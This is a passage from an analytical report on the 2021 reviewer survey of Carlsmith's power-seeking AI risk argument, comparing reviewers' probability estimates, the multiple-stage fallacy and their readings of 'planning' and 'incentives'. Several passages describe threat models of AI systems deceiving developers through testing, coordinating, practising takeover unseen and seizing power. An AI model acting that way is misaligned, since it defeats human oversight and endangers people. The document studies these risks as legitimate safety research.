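
The survey asked reviewers about the premises before asking for an overall probability. With the reverse order, comparing the overall probability with the product of the premise probabilities would have directly revealed any format effect. Eight of the nine reviewers with complete answers gave an overall estimate close to their product. The largest difference among them in percentage points is Levinstein's, with an overall estimate of 12% and a product of 11.4%. These eight may have agreed with their products on reflection, or they may have just multiplied and written down the result.

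Kokotajlo is the exception. His six answers multiply to 44%, but his stated overall estimate is 65%. He later posted a chart under Carlsmith's collection showing the forecast his six answers imply, and explained that his real forecast was "somewhat more pessimistic" for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy, the worry that chains of premises produce totals that are too low.

Small changes to his answers would close the gap. If his 77% for Timelines stays the same, the other five answers must average about 97% to reach 65%, and they now average about 89%. (These are geometric averages, meaning the single figure that would give the same product if it replaced all five answers.) An average difference of eight percentage points per premise is small when the questions are as loose as whether incentives will be "strong".

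Lifland's 30% is the product of his probabilities for the six premises. His higher figure of 35–40% also covers AI catastrophes outside those premises, so the difference isn't evidence that the answer format affected his estimate.

The table shows no gap for Garfinkel because he reported his product of 0.4%. But he wrote under the collected reviews that he was "a little surprised" by how small it was and would have predicted "closer to a couple percent". He thought the large number of premises might have biased his answer downwards, and Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic to this view. If "a couple percent" means 2%, the change in format made a fivefold difference, which is about as large as the range of answers to Alignment Difficulty without Thorstad.

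We should treat the 2% with caution, because Garfinkel had already seen the answer when he recalled what he would have predicted, so it isn't a separate estimate. But if we accept both men's remarks, the gap between their estimates shrinks from a factor of 108 to about 33, and format accounts for roughly a quarter of the original gap on a logarithmic scale.

Garfinkel also wrote, in his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that he found High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment hard to judge separately, and would rather skip the first and estimate disempowerment directly. His separate answers of 50% and 30% multiply to 15%. Nobody asked him for a direct estimate, so we don't know whether it would also have been 15%.

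Soares used the three-premise version, which avoids most of the divisions. His final answer, 95%, covers High-Impact Failures, Disempowerment and Catastrophe together. The closest equivalent for the others is the product of their last three answers, which is 84% for Kokotajlo and 25% for Carlsmith. The comparison is inexact because the others assumed strong incentives and Soares didn't.

He also tried the longer version. Working quickly and rounding to the nearest five points, he gave the six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%, compared with 77% for the shorter version. This is the only case in which the same person estimated both versions in the same set of comments, and the difference is small. Part of it may be due to rounding. Two equally likely steps that should combine to 95% need about 97.5% each, but someone rounding to the nearest five points has to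 choose between 95% and 100%.

Soares thought 77% was too low partly because some catastrophes fall outside the premises. He also expected his conditional probabilities to rise if he thought about them longer, and only this second reason would be a format effect.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In the best-known example, the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and concluded that Trump would probably fail, but he won. Soares cited this forecast as a case of the mistake he suspected in Carlsmith's report.

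Soares argued that people like to look reasonably uncertain about each step. If "reasonably uncertain" means about 50%, an argument with n steps gives a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, regardless of its subject. Six steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, close to their geometric mean, and Soares worried that the argument's structure had largely determined the estimate.

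The reviewers' answers fit this only in part. The eight complete sets other than Thorstad's contain 48 answers, of which only ten are between 40% and 60% and eleven are 90% or higher. But none of the eight gave any premise except Catastrophe more than 95%, and that could be enough to affect their overall estimates. Someone who believes a catastrophe is 50% likely needs to average 89% across six premises for the product to match that belief. If they are reluctant to answer so confidently and say 80% each time, the product is 26%.

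Neither version can explain Thorstad's total, which is about 70,000 times lower than 1 in 64. A reviewer trying to look reasonably uncertain would not answer 0.1%.

Another of Soares's points could apply to Thorstad, though. If someone gives a premise a 0.1% chance and then has to imagine a world where it came true, they may have been wrong about something that also affects the later premises. Soares thinks that after a few such surprises, the later probabilities should become very high, so high that dividing the argument into even more steps would barely change the total. Thorstad gave Disempowerment 0.5%, assuming that Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures had both come true. He may have imagined that world carefully and still expected humanity to recover, or he may have carried over his doubts from the world he actually expected.

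Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so if the total is wrong, either the probabilities are wrong or the total leaves out other ways to reach the same result.

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some arguments do require many things to go a certain way. He gave the example of a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Each part makes the whole less likely, so anyone estimating it should multiply the probabilities of the parts. He thought the AI argument had at least two separate parts, that advanced AI arrives and that people die as a result, and he regarded three as close to the minimum.

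Carlsmith thinks forecasters should deal with hidden connections between the premises by stating them. If Trump's chances at every stage depended on whether he was a really effective campaigner, a forecaster should ask about that first. Carlsmith had some trouble finding an equivalent for AI. The difficulty of alignment has little to do with when AI arrives or how well society responds, so these aren't obviously correlated. The connections he could think of included a sudden jump in AI capabilities, general incompetence, and the possibility that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, is "right about stuff in general". He did concede that worlds with a trillion dollars of damage are also more likely to be worlds in which AI systems take over completely, and was considering a higher figure for Disempowerment for that reason.

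A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith's forum post sharing the report, also guessed that the fallacy was a methodological crux behind their different overall probabilities. Another, writing under the reviews, pointed out that one can always add premises the argument requires, such as that vacuum collapse hasn't destroyed the universe. For someone unwilling to go above 99% on any premise, ten such additions lower the total by almost 10% (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), although none of them is in serious doubt. This commenter suggested that people should hesitate less to give very high probabilities than very low ones, because giving a premise 100% is no bolder than leaving it out.

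Carlsmith's premises leave out some catastrophes, such as those where alignment is easy and people get it wrong anyway. He did not expect these to make up anywhere near half of the total risk. If he is right, including them would less than double his estimate, which is far too little to explain the gap between his 5% and Soares's 77%.

Soares was not satisfied with Carlsmith's alternative versions that ask whether things will turn out fine. In those versions, humanity survives if any one of several things goes right. Someone who gives each of six such chances 50% will conclude that survival is 63/64 likely, which is the same bias. He wanted an argument in which several things must all go right for humanity to survive. If there are three of them and a cautious person gives them 50%, 75% and 60% (not Soares's own figures), the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that such a calculation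 depends on whether all three things are necessary, since a research community that isn't very competent might still solve the alignment problem if it turns out to be easy.

Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2022). He thinks the survey directs attention to avoiding a catastrophe, when people should ask how humanity could make one extremely unlikely. If any new developer can build a dangerous system, it isn't enough for the first few to be careful, and very high probabilities of disaster may be justified even though they feel overconfident. Carlsmith thought this framing overcorrected, because the chance of reaching a good future also depends on whether people misuse aligned systems or end up with a mediocre result for reasons unrelated to power-seeking AI.

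In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment gave superforecasters a very similar survey, adding a question that the 2021 reviewers were not asked. After describing the worry that splitting a forecast into stages can distort the overall estimate, the company asked whether the product of the forecasters' probabilities for the premises differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. The direct estimate was limited to worlds in which all six premises are true, so catastrophes outside the premises should not affect the comparison.

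## What reviewers took "planning" and "strategic awareness" to mean

Ben Garfinkel and Joe Carlsmith both thought planning mattered for AI risk, but they meant different things by the word. They discovered this through Carlsmith's replies in Garfinkel's copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*, and then through the comments under the collected reviews. This is the best-documented difference of reading among the reviewers.

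An APS system has to engage in agentic planning, so a disagreement about what "planning" means could change the probability a reviewer gives almost any premise. It probably had little effect on the estimates for Timelines, which Garfinkel put at 30% and Carlsmith at 65%, but it may have affected those for Alignment Difficulty more.

### Two meanings of "planning"

Garfinkel defines planning in terms of a system's policy, the rule that links each input to an action. To improve its policy, a system needs evidence about how different versions would perform. It can get this evidence by trying things in the real world or by using a simulation that predicts what would happen. Garfinkel calls it planning when the system uses a simulation, especially if the simulation seems to be inside the system. For example, someone who has to leave immediately to run several errands might take an inefficient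 route. With a few minutes to think, they would probably find a better one without learning anything new about the streets.

Carlsmith used "planning" to mean predicting the results of different actions and choosing one on that basis, as people do when they plan a trip to a distant place or work out how to cut down a tree. It doesn't matter to him whether the planner also gets better at choosing in general, and his report specifies that an agentic planner need not be able to keep learning while in use.

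Whether a feedforward network with frozen weights can plan depends on which of the two definitions is used. In such a network, information passes once through a fixed series of layers, and the weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, no longer change. Garfinkel couldn't see how a network like this could plan, however large it was. Carlsmith thought it could run simulations within its layers and choose an action based on the results, which he would count as planning.

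### AlphaGo with and without search

In the comments under the reviews that Carlsmith collected, Garfinkel explained his view using AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. AlphaGo combines neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores what might happen after different moves. Without the search, the network plays the move that its training has led it to rank highest.

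Garfinkel thought a network without search could play as well as a human if it had enough training. But it would not work through how a game might continue, the way human players do, and giving it more time on a move would not produce a better one. If AlphaGo was planning both with and without search, he didn't know what the word "planning" was supposed to distinguish, or why the distinction mattered for safety.

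Kokotajlo replied that AlphaGo's network probably wasn't simulating games in any detail, but that a much larger network with much more training eventually would, because the simplest circuit that scored highly would work that way. Garfinkel said he would probably disagree. He said that feedforward networks can't plan in a strict sense of "planning", but conceivably could in a loose sense, if a single pass through the network involved roughly the same computations as a tree search. He thought this would take a huge number of layers, because planning tends to involve many steps in sequence.

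Kokotajlo agreed that eight layers, the number Garfinkel had mentioned, were too few. People often ponder for minutes, at about 100 sequential steps per second, so one minute comes to roughly 6,000 steps. Another commenter doubted that the number had to be so large, since a search gets much of its benefit from the first few possibilities it examines and a network can reuse its layers.

Carlsmith then suggested two labels:

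- **Joe-planning:** something like simulations take place, and they help determine the output.
- **Ben-planning:** something like simulations take place, and the system's overall policy ends up different and better as a result.

To tell them apart, he imagined giving a system the same input twice. If the simulations it ran the first time could help it do better the second time, it would be Ben-planning. Joe-planning doesn't require this improvement. He thought people generally do both, because someone who worked on a problem yesterday is usually better prepared for it today.

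This test doesn't quite match what Garfinkel described. AlphaGo with search was his own example of planning, but its weights stay fixed while it plays. Unless it saves the results of a search, it will have to repeat the search when it meets the same position in another game, and it will play no better. But it would choose a better move with more time to search, which was the feature Garfinkel emphasised. The labels therefore conflate two things he might have meant.

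| | Simulations help choose the action | More thinking time improves the action | Thinking once helps next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with search | Yes | Yes | Only if it saves the results |
| AlphaGo without search | Probably not | No | No |
| A person planning errands | Yes | Usually | Usually |

Carlsmith discussed thinking time as a separate matter. He pointed out that a Joe-planner could have a setting for how far ahead it searches, and that a Ben-planner could have no such setting that anyone knew how to adjust.

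### What they still disagreed about

Replacing "planning" with these descriptions is a version of the elimination test, and it settled most of the dispute about feedforward networks. Garfinkel agreed that a network with enough layers might simulate the results of its actions, and Carlsmith accepted that a shallow one would struggle to do much simulation. They could still disagree about whether training tends to produce such simulations. Garfinkel had no strong view on this and didn't think it mattered much in practice, because he expected other kinds of network to be more important. He had raised the case mainly to find out what each of them meant by "planning".

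The dispute about whether useful tasks require planning was also partly about what words meant. Garfinkel wrote in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that a learner with enough experience can do anything a planner can, though he admitted the point might be pedantic. Carlsmith asked him to imagine landing on a new planet and having to build a working car from its strange materials before a deadline. It was hard to see how any system could do this without predicting the results of its actions.

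These claims are compatible, since a system might learn from experience how to make such predictions. Its behaviour would then be a product of learning in Garfinkel's terms and also count as planning in Carlsmith's. That leaves open how much a system can achieve without any simulation. Carlsmith leaned towards thinking that many tasks need simulation, but he was surprised by how much AI could do in a more "sphexish" way, meaning through rigid routines like those of the *Sphex* wasp. Garfinkel expected systems without planning to be dramatically less efficient to develop, because few domains offer enough real experience to learn from. Both men gave Incentives 80%, so any remaining disagreement had no visible effect on that answer.

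They disagreed more about why planning should make power-seeking likely. Garfinkel thought planning doesn't lead to any special class of behaviour. A chess program that plays enough games will learn to protect its queen whether or not it can plan. He thought planning might be dangerous mainly because it can hide a system's progress. If a villain had to learn to take over the world by trial and error, as people learn to ride a bicycle, somebody would probably notice the failed attempts and stop him. But if a system practised in a simulation nobody could interpret, its mistakes could go unnoticed.

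Carlsmith mainly worried that a system with a good model of the world can notice that power would be useful. Developers might build several Joe-planners that don't seek power, then train one that can run more sophisticated simulations. In some situations, that system might realise that seizing power or deceiving its developers would help it achieve its objectives, even if it hasn't practised doing so and isn't a Ben-planner. Carlsmith agreed that Ben-planning adds another danger, because a system that can change its policy without new data is more likely to behave unexpectedly.

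The two concerns can both be right, and neither depends on which definition of "planning" is correct, but they could lead to different probabilities. If the danger comes from hidden practice, developers can reduce it by making simulations easier to inspect or by preventing systems from learning in them. Those measures would help less against a system that recognises an opportunity the first time it sees one. Garfinkel had some sympathy with the idea that planning substantially increases risk, but he felt "fairly confused" about it and wanted more analysis than the report contained. He was unsure how planning leads to danger, which doesn't mean he misread the premise.

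Garfinkel suspected that differences in how people think about planning were an underappreciated source of disagreement about AI risk. He may be right, but we can't tell from this exchange how large the effect is, because nobody asked him to answer the survey again using Carlsmith's definition, and the spreadsheet still lists the answers from his original review.

### Whether Garfinkel's reading lowered his 30%

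AlphaGo, which existed years before the survey, is a planner in both Carlsmith's and Garfinkel's senses, and Carlsmith's report cites it as an example of agentic planning. It isn't an APS system, because its model of the world covers only the Go board and skill at Go doesn't give anyone much power. Timelines therefore depends mostly on when planners will acquire strategic awareness and advanced capability. Garfinkel's stricter sense of "planning" would exclude feedforward networks that simulate in a single pass, but he didn't expect those to be the important systems.

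His comments on advanced capability could have mattered more. He pointed out that large networks of people and software, not individuals, carry out many of the tasks in the definition. Thousands of people with different skills have worked on the International Space Station, for example. An AI system that fully automates engineering would have to replace all of them, which is much harder than outperforming one excellent engineer.

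Garfinkel's reading doesn't seem to explain his 30% estimate, because Carlsmith had the same thing in mind. Carlsmith's report also describes a system that can almost fully automate the tasks in question. Garfinkel summarised the argument as beginning with the full automation of large and important areas of human activity, and Carlsmith replied that this was basically in line with what he meant. Garfinkel gave no reason next to his 30%. The best guess is that he was more doubtful about AI progress, though he may still have pictured something somewhat different from what Carlsmith did.

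Garfinkel also suggested that it might be better for the definition to leave out loose networks of thousands of separate models, because their risks could depend more on how people connect the models than on how they train each one. Carlsmith shared some of this concern. He wrote that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who tried to predict its behaviour by treating it as a very big human would often go wrong. Still, he didn't want people to conclude that there is nothing to worry about if AI turns out to be modular.

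Garfinkel's other proposal was to define an APS system as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant, long-lasting power over its users. Carlsmith liked the underlying idea, but noted that this would include an oracle, a system that can produce plans on request without using them to pursue anything. Excluding modular systems would lower the probability of Timelines, while including oracles would raise it. But Garfinkel offered both proposals as improvements to the survey's definition, and there is no sign that he used either when he answered.

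Garfinkel's unease about the word "objectives" probably affected a different premise. He described a couch potato who plays video games, sometimes works a little, and thinks about going to the gym before deciding to stay in. This person plans and is strategically aware, but is not much like what readers imagine when they hear about agents pursuing objectives. Garfinkel worried that this language makes harmless systems seem harder to build than they are.

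Carlsmith agreed that a couch potato meets both conditions. He thought the difficulty was building something equally harmless that also outperforms people at science, strategy and persuasion. Both sides agreed on what the terms cover, so their disagreement was about how such a system would behave.

Garfinkel said that his concerns about "objectives" helped explain why the report's discussion of alignment hadn't convinced him, and he called Alignment Difficulty the most important point of disagreement. He gave it 15%, against Carlsmith's 40%. On a logarithmic scale, that premise accounts for 39% of the gap between their totals, and Timelines accounts for 30%. If the argument about planning changed Garfinkel's total, it probably did so mainly through Alignment Difficulty. The part of the argument that remains there after the rewording is about how AI systems will behave.

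### Aschenbrenner on strategic awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner put Timelines at 25%. In his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he wrote that much, perhaps most, of the difficulty lay in strategic awareness. He described this as a capacity for long-range planning, and considered it much harder to achieve than a human-level language model. He had in mind long-term deception, in which a system would have to seem harmless during extensive testing and then widespread use, while coordinating with similar systems that were doing the same, until together they had enough power to reveal their intentions.

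The definition requires less than that. Carlsmith explains strategic awareness as the ability to answer certain questions about as well as humans can, such as what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. Many people could answer those questions but couldn't keep up a conspiracy for years. Aschenbrenner also found the distinction between agentic planning and strategic awareness unclear, and Carlsmith replied that strategic awareness is about how sophisticated a planner's models are.

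Carlsmith agreed with Aschenbrenner that the long-range planning would probably have to be quite sophisticated, and that a human-level language model wouldn't necessarily be capable of it. But he was worried about more than deception, and he didn't think the systems would need to coordinate. He also pointed out that he was already forecasting something more advanced than a human-level language model, so the difficulty Aschenbrenner described was at least partly included in his 65% estimate.

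It isn't clear whether Aschenbrenner's 25% was for the survey's definition or for the more demanding kind of system he described. He wrote that he would give "APS systems like this" a substantially lower probability than very powerful AI in general, which suggests he meant the demanding kind. Elsewhere he predicted that "the truly dangerous APS systems" would arrive well after simpler AI, which could mean he also recognised less dangerous APS systems.

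The reading could explain the whole 40-point gap with Carlsmith only if Aschenbrenner saw a 40% chance that, by 2070, people will be able to build systems that meet the survey's definition but none capable of long-term deception. That would be a high probability, and he never gave a figure for it. He explained his estimate by saying he expected AI to reach human level in other respects long before it could plan in this way. This forecast would lower his estimate under any definition that requires more than a very good language model. His reading may have lowered it further, but the forecast alone could account for much of the gap.

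Aschenbrenner calculated that his total would be about 1.3% with Carlsmith's 65% for Timelines, compared with about 0.5% with his own 25%. That would raise his total by a factor of 2.6, but Carlsmith's total is roughly ten times his. Even if he had completely misread "strategic awareness", correcting his Timelines answer alone would leave his total almost four times lower than Carlsmith's.

The 1.3% may also be misleading, because it comes from changing Timelines to 65% and leaving his later answers alone, when those answers depended on the same picture of APS systems as his Timelines answer. He said his longer timelines were an important part of his optimism about alignment, since people would have more experience and better tools by the time dangerous systems appeared. He might have been less hopeful about the later premises if he had expected APS systems as early as Carlsmith did. If he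 had instead relaxed the definition, the additional systems would probably have been easier to stop.

### Other doubts about the definition

Three more reviewers had trouble with the definition, according to the short summaries of their objections in the public spreadsheet. All three gave answers to Timelines at least as high as Carlsmith's, unless Anonymous 2's answer was really "above 0.99%".

| Reviewer | Comment on the definition | Timelines |
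|---|---|---|
| Wallace | None in the spreadsheet's summary | 10% |
| Aschenbrenner | Emphasised advanced long-range planning | 25% |
| Garfinkel | Used "planning" in a stricter sense and proposed changes | 30% |
| Lifland | Wanted more clarity about strategic awareness | 65% |
| Thorstad | Wanted more clarity about agentic planning and the scope of strategic awareness | 75% |
| Anonymous 2 | Was hesitant about the definition of APS systems | Above 99%, or possibly above 0.99% |

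The reviewers who wanted a clearer definition didn't consistently give low answers, and the lowest answer came from someone whose summary mentions longer timelines but no problem with the wording. Six people are too few to establish a pattern. A reviewer who finds a term unclear might read it as easy to satisfy or as demanding, and the summaries don't show which reading Lifland, Thorstad and Anonymous 2 chose.

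Thorstad later restated the premises in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, replacing "APS systems" with "relevantly powerful and agentic" ones. Among the ways to challenge the first premise, he lists doubts about whether anyone could, by 2070, build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity. That is a higher bar than Carlsmith's definition. Anyone who used it in the survey should have given Timelines a lower probability and, other things being equal, Disempowerment a higher one. Thorstad's answers of 75% and 0.5% show the opposite pattern, so they give no reason to think that a demanding definition of APS systems produced his very low overall estimate.

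Anonymous 2's Timelines entry has little effect on the overall estimate, even though the two possible figures differ by a factor of 100. Read literally, "above 0.99%" rules out very little and is consistent with 99%. Even if this reviewer considered Timelines, Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures all certain, the other three answers would keep the product below 0.0005%. Timelines could matter more if the very low answer for Catastrophe came from a misreading. If Catastrophe were also certain, the upper limit would rise to 0.5%, and the hundredfold difference in Timelines would be worth resolving.

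### A disagreement about progress

Kokotajlo and Carlsmith also argued about Timelines under the collected reviews, but mostly about what to expect from larger models. Kokotajlo asked people to imagine training AI with 12 orders of magnitude (a trillion times) more computing power than developers used in 2020. He argued that anyone at least 80% confident that this would be enough for transformative AI should also think there is a substantial chance that six orders of magnitude (a million times) would be enough.

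Carlsmith at first took this to be a general rule that the probability for six orders of magnitude must be at least half the probability for twelve, and rejected it. After Kokotajlo explained it with graphs, Carlsmith accepted something close to the claim for a person who starts at 80%. Carlsmith's own probabilities were 65% for twelve orders of magnitude and 25% for six, which still differed from Kokotajlo's after the misunderstanding was cleared up.

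Kokotajlo and Carlsmith both thought the trends in GPT-style text-prediction models would probably continue for at least the next few orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo thought the models would gain a broad range of abilities as they grew, including some that nobody could extrapolate from existing tests. Carlsmith was less sure that better results on those tests would lead to APS systems. By Kokotajlo's account, both expected human-level text prediction and superhuman scores on multiple-choice tests, and the open question was whether APS systems would come with them.

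Kokotajlo put the probability of APS systems by 2030 at 50%, and Carlsmith put it at 20%. Their estimates were closer in the survey, which asked about 2070. Kokotajlo gave 77% and Carlsmith gave 65%.

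## "Strong incentives"

Reviewers' estimates of the probability that people will have strong incentives to build APS systems, once they can afford to, range from 20% to 90%. The premise doesn't specify who needs the incentive, what APS systems should be compared with, or whether the incentive must still be strong after subtracting the risks. Two reviewers could therefore expect the same market for AI and still give different probabilities.

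### What the phrase leaves open

Carlsmith opens his discussion by asking whether relevant actors will have strong incentives, "especially on a widespread scale", but the premise itself has no such phrase. Suppose that in 2050 one army and two large AI companies badly want an APS system, while everyone else is happy with simpler software. Someone who requires only a few eager developers would call the incentives strong, but someone thinking about the whole economy would not.

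Estimates of the incentive to build APS systems also depend on the alternative, because almost any capable AI is attractive compared with no AI. Carlsmith assumes that people will want to automate advanced capabilities and asks whether they will also want planning and strategic awareness, so he is comparing APS systems with capable AI that lacks one or both of those properties.

The premise doesn't require APS systems to be the better choice for every job. Carlsmith expects non-APS systems to play a key role in the economy whether or not the premise is true, and he counts it as false only in futures where they are "basically the only game in town". He could still call the premise true if APS systems did a tenth of the work, while a reviewer who thought they had to be the better choice for most jobs would call it false.

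It can also be unclear which side of the comparison a product belongs on. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning with separate systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks a plan into smaller tasks. None of them is an APS system, but together they plan with strategic awareness, so demand for the combination can support the premise. A reviewer who expected companies to work this way but saw this as using specialised tools might have counted the same forecast against the premise.

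When deployment is risky, whether a reviewer finds a strong incentive or none can depend on whose losses they subtract. Suppose an APS system would earn a company an extra $100 million but has a 5% chance of causing $4 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so society loses $100 million on average. If the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected cost is $20 million and it still gains $80 million on average.

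Carlsmith lists the dangers of APS systems, along with moral concern for the systems themselves, among the reasons the economy might favour other kinds of AI. This suggests that risks can weaken an incentive only as far as they influence decision-makers, and he notes that some will be less cautious than others. Fear of a system also makes it less attractive to deploy, which affects Alignment Difficulty, so a careless reviewer could count the same fear twice.

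The survey also left out the words "and deploy", which appear in the report's introduction. This makes the survey's version easier to satisfy, because a laboratory might want to build an APS system for research, or to avoid falling behind a rival, without wanting to release it. Carlsmith's 80% was also for the version about building, so he and the reviewers were answering the same question in this respect.

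### The flammable tables

Under the survey's footnote, there is an incentive to build flammable tables if they are the cheapest to make. So customers don't have to want planning or strategic awareness for its own sake for there to be an incentive to build APS systems. If a hospital wants only accurate diagnoses, and training an APS system is the cheapest way to get them, the hospital's money creates an incentive to build one. The table example also shows that a known drawback doesn't cancel an incentive by itself, because buyers would rather their tables didn't burn.

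But the footnote doesn't specify how to measure the incentive. Suppose a table sells for $200, and a carpenter can make a flammable one for $100 or a fire-resistant one for $110. The flammable table earns the carpenter $100 more than making nothing, but only $10 more than making the fire-resistant one. If fire-resistant wood didn't exist, the incentive would clearly be $100. For APS systems, the choice of comparison matters most if they are only slightly cheaper than other AI that does the same job.

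In the report, Carlsmith adds that there would still be incentives to make flammable tables even if people would pay more for fire-resistant ones. If the fire-resistant table sold for $230, it would earn the carpenter $120, so a carpenter who cared only about money would stop making flammable ones. In Carlsmith's sense, then, an incentive to build something doesn't have to be stronger than the incentive to build something else, which makes the premise easier to satisfy. Neither version of the example shows how large an incentive has to be to count as strong.

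### Why people might build them

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect APS systems, and puts the most weight on their usefulness. Planning helps an agent get results in a complicated, unfamiliar environment where it can't keep trying things until something works. Selling a new product, running an experiment and winning a war all happen in environments like this. Even a system that only answers questions might benefit from planning which data to look at.

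He is also wary of this argument because people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task needs. They might have expected a program to need high-level planning to play the video game StarCraft or write complex code, but it was unclear whether the systems that did these things in 2021 planned at all. Self-driving cars managed with little broad understanding of their surroundings. His main doubt about the premise is that other tasks might turn out the same way.

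The second reason concerns the available techniques. Most useful tasks may come with too little data to train a separate system for each, so developers might do better to train one planner with a broad picture of the world and then adapt it to particular jobs. Strategic awareness may also be hard to leave out, since a model trained on huge amounts of internet text will learn a lot about its own situation.

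Finally, planning and strategic awareness might appear without anyone intending them. A system trained only to predict text could start planning internally because this improves its predictions. Carlsmith explicitly counts this case and the previous one as incentives, although in everyday English nobody has an incentive to do something by accident. A reviewer who forgot his definition could have left both cases out.

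### Two people who said 80%

Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel both answered 80%, but for different reasons. In his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner gave the most weight to usefulness. He thought AI might need to be an APS system to cause explosive economic growth. Systems that only answer questions might make human workers more productive without being able to replace them, in which case the rewards for building APS systems would be "extremely large".

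Garfinkel wrote in his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions* that available techniques were the main reason he found compelling for expecting strong incentives to build planners. He considered planners much more efficient to develop, but not inherently more useful.

He was less sure that planning would appear as a byproduct, because some training methods probably don't allow it, however sophisticated the system becomes. If planning did emerge this way, he thought it would probably be very hard to stop planners from developing strategic awareness in some circumstances. If engineers designed the planning deliberately, they would have a better chance of keeping out threatening abilities, such as predicting that killing an overseer would prevent a shutdown. He still expected this to be very difficult.

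Suppose non-planning AI could replace human workers but cost ten times as much to develop. Aschenbrenner's main reason would no longer apply, but Garfinkel's would be unaffected. If both were asked for the probability that APS systems can do valuable work that no other AI could do at any price, they might give quite different answers.

The two reviewers may also have meant different things by an APS system, since Garfinkel uses a stricter sense of planning and Aschenbrenner emphasizes long-term deception. But their different reasons don't prove that they read the premise differently, because both arguments support it as the footnote defines it.

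Reviewers could see Carlsmith's figure in the report, which may have helped produce the agreement. Aschenbrenner's entire answer to the probability question was "Joe gives 80%; that seems right to me". If he hadn't seen Carlsmith's figure, he might have chosen 70% or 95%. Tarsney and Wallace also gave 80%, though that doesn't show that they copied it.

### The low answers

The short summaries of reviewers' objections in the public spreadsheet contain a likely reason for only one of the four low answers. Anonymous 1, who gave 50%, thought that demand for machine-learning products might slow. This market forecast would lower the probability on any reading that depends on how much people will pay for AI.

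Anonymous 2 also gave 50%, and wanted more discussion of present and future technology as a whole. This reviewer might have expected other systems to leave little room for APS systems, but that connection isn't in the summary. One of Nanda's objections is that the report treats deployment too much as a rational weighing of costs and benefits and gives too little attention to people's biases. That objection concerns the decision to release a system, so it doesn't explain why he gave 50% to strong incentives for building one. Any of these reviewers might also have chosen 50% because the question was too vague for them to favour either answer.

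Thorstad gave Timelines 75% and Strong incentives 20%, so he thought APS systems would probably become feasible without strong incentives to build them. He might have expected simpler AI to do the same work, counted the risks against the incentives, or had a high standard for "strong". His request for more clarity about planning and strategic awareness fits several of these possibilities.

Thorstad's 2026 criticism concerns what an APS system would do once built, so it doesn't settle the question of incentives. A person could doubt that such systems would seek power and still expect every large company to want one.

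### The demand for agents in 2026

Companies now sell AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing a program, testing it and fixing the errors. AI developers spend far more than $1 billion a year trying to make AI more capable, and much of this work aims at better agents. Anyone who would have called $1 billion a year a strong incentive in 2021 should now accept that there are strong incentives to build AI that plans.

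Whether this makes the premise true depends on how the premise is read. Using the table as evidence assumes that today's agents are similar enough to APS systems that demand for the agents is evidence about demand for APS systems.

| What has to be true | How it looks in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Some developers have a lot to gain from APS systems, compared with having no AI | Already looks true |
| Developers have a lot to gain even after subtracting the losses they expect to bear themselves | Looks true for now, since they keep building more capable agents |
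| APS systems are much better value than the best AI without planning or strategic awareness | Open |
| APS systems are worth building after everyone's losses are subtracted | Open |

Sales figures can't settle the third reading because they don't show what customers would have paid for a product that did the same job without planning. An office that buys an agent to process invoices may not care how it works. Developers' choice to build agents is some evidence that planning helps, but another approach might overtake agents before APS systems become feasible. Simpler systems might even automate most intellectual work first, and strong incentives to build APS systems might appear only afterwards. The premise could then be true by 2070 even though APS systems had played no part in that automation.

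Strategic awareness is like flammability in a table, a property that comes with what the buyer wants. Customers don't usually pay for a program that understands what would happen if someone shut it down, but they do want one that can read documents and follow complicated instructions. The language models that do this well learned about computers, companies and shutdowns from the same text they learned those skills from. Under the footnote, demand for the useful abilities therefore also counts as an incentive to build strategically aware systems.

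In his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel suggested that the best test of whether planning can emerge would be whether some models perform dramatically better with more "time to think". Since 2024, AI companies have released reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering and often do much better at mathematics and programming with more steps. But developers deliberately train the models to do this, so the results are better evidence that planning is useful and that available techniques can produce it than that it arises as an accidental byproduct.

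None of this shows what Thorstad or the other reviewers meant in 2021. A reviewer who gave a low estimate may have underestimated the demand for agents or had in mind a comparison that is still unresolved.

### How much the phrase could have mattered

Apart from Thorstad, eight reviewers gave complete answers. If they had all given Incentives the same probability and kept their other answers, the variance of their totals on a logarithmic scale would have fallen by only about 1%. Raising Nanda's 50% to 80%, for example, would move his total further from the middle of the group, from 9% to 14%.

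The effect is larger for Thorstad. The difference between his answer and Kokotajlo's accounts for about 10% of the gap between their products on a logarithmic scale. Different readings of "strong" can directly explain at most that 10%, and they explain all of it only if the two men had no real disagreement about incentives.

A different reading could also change the later answers, but Carlsmith's figures suggest this would change his total only slightly. They imply a 15% probability of Alignment Difficulty under weak incentives. With that figure and his last three answers unchanged, a reading so loose that Incentives was certain to be true would raise his total from 5.1% to about 5.6%.

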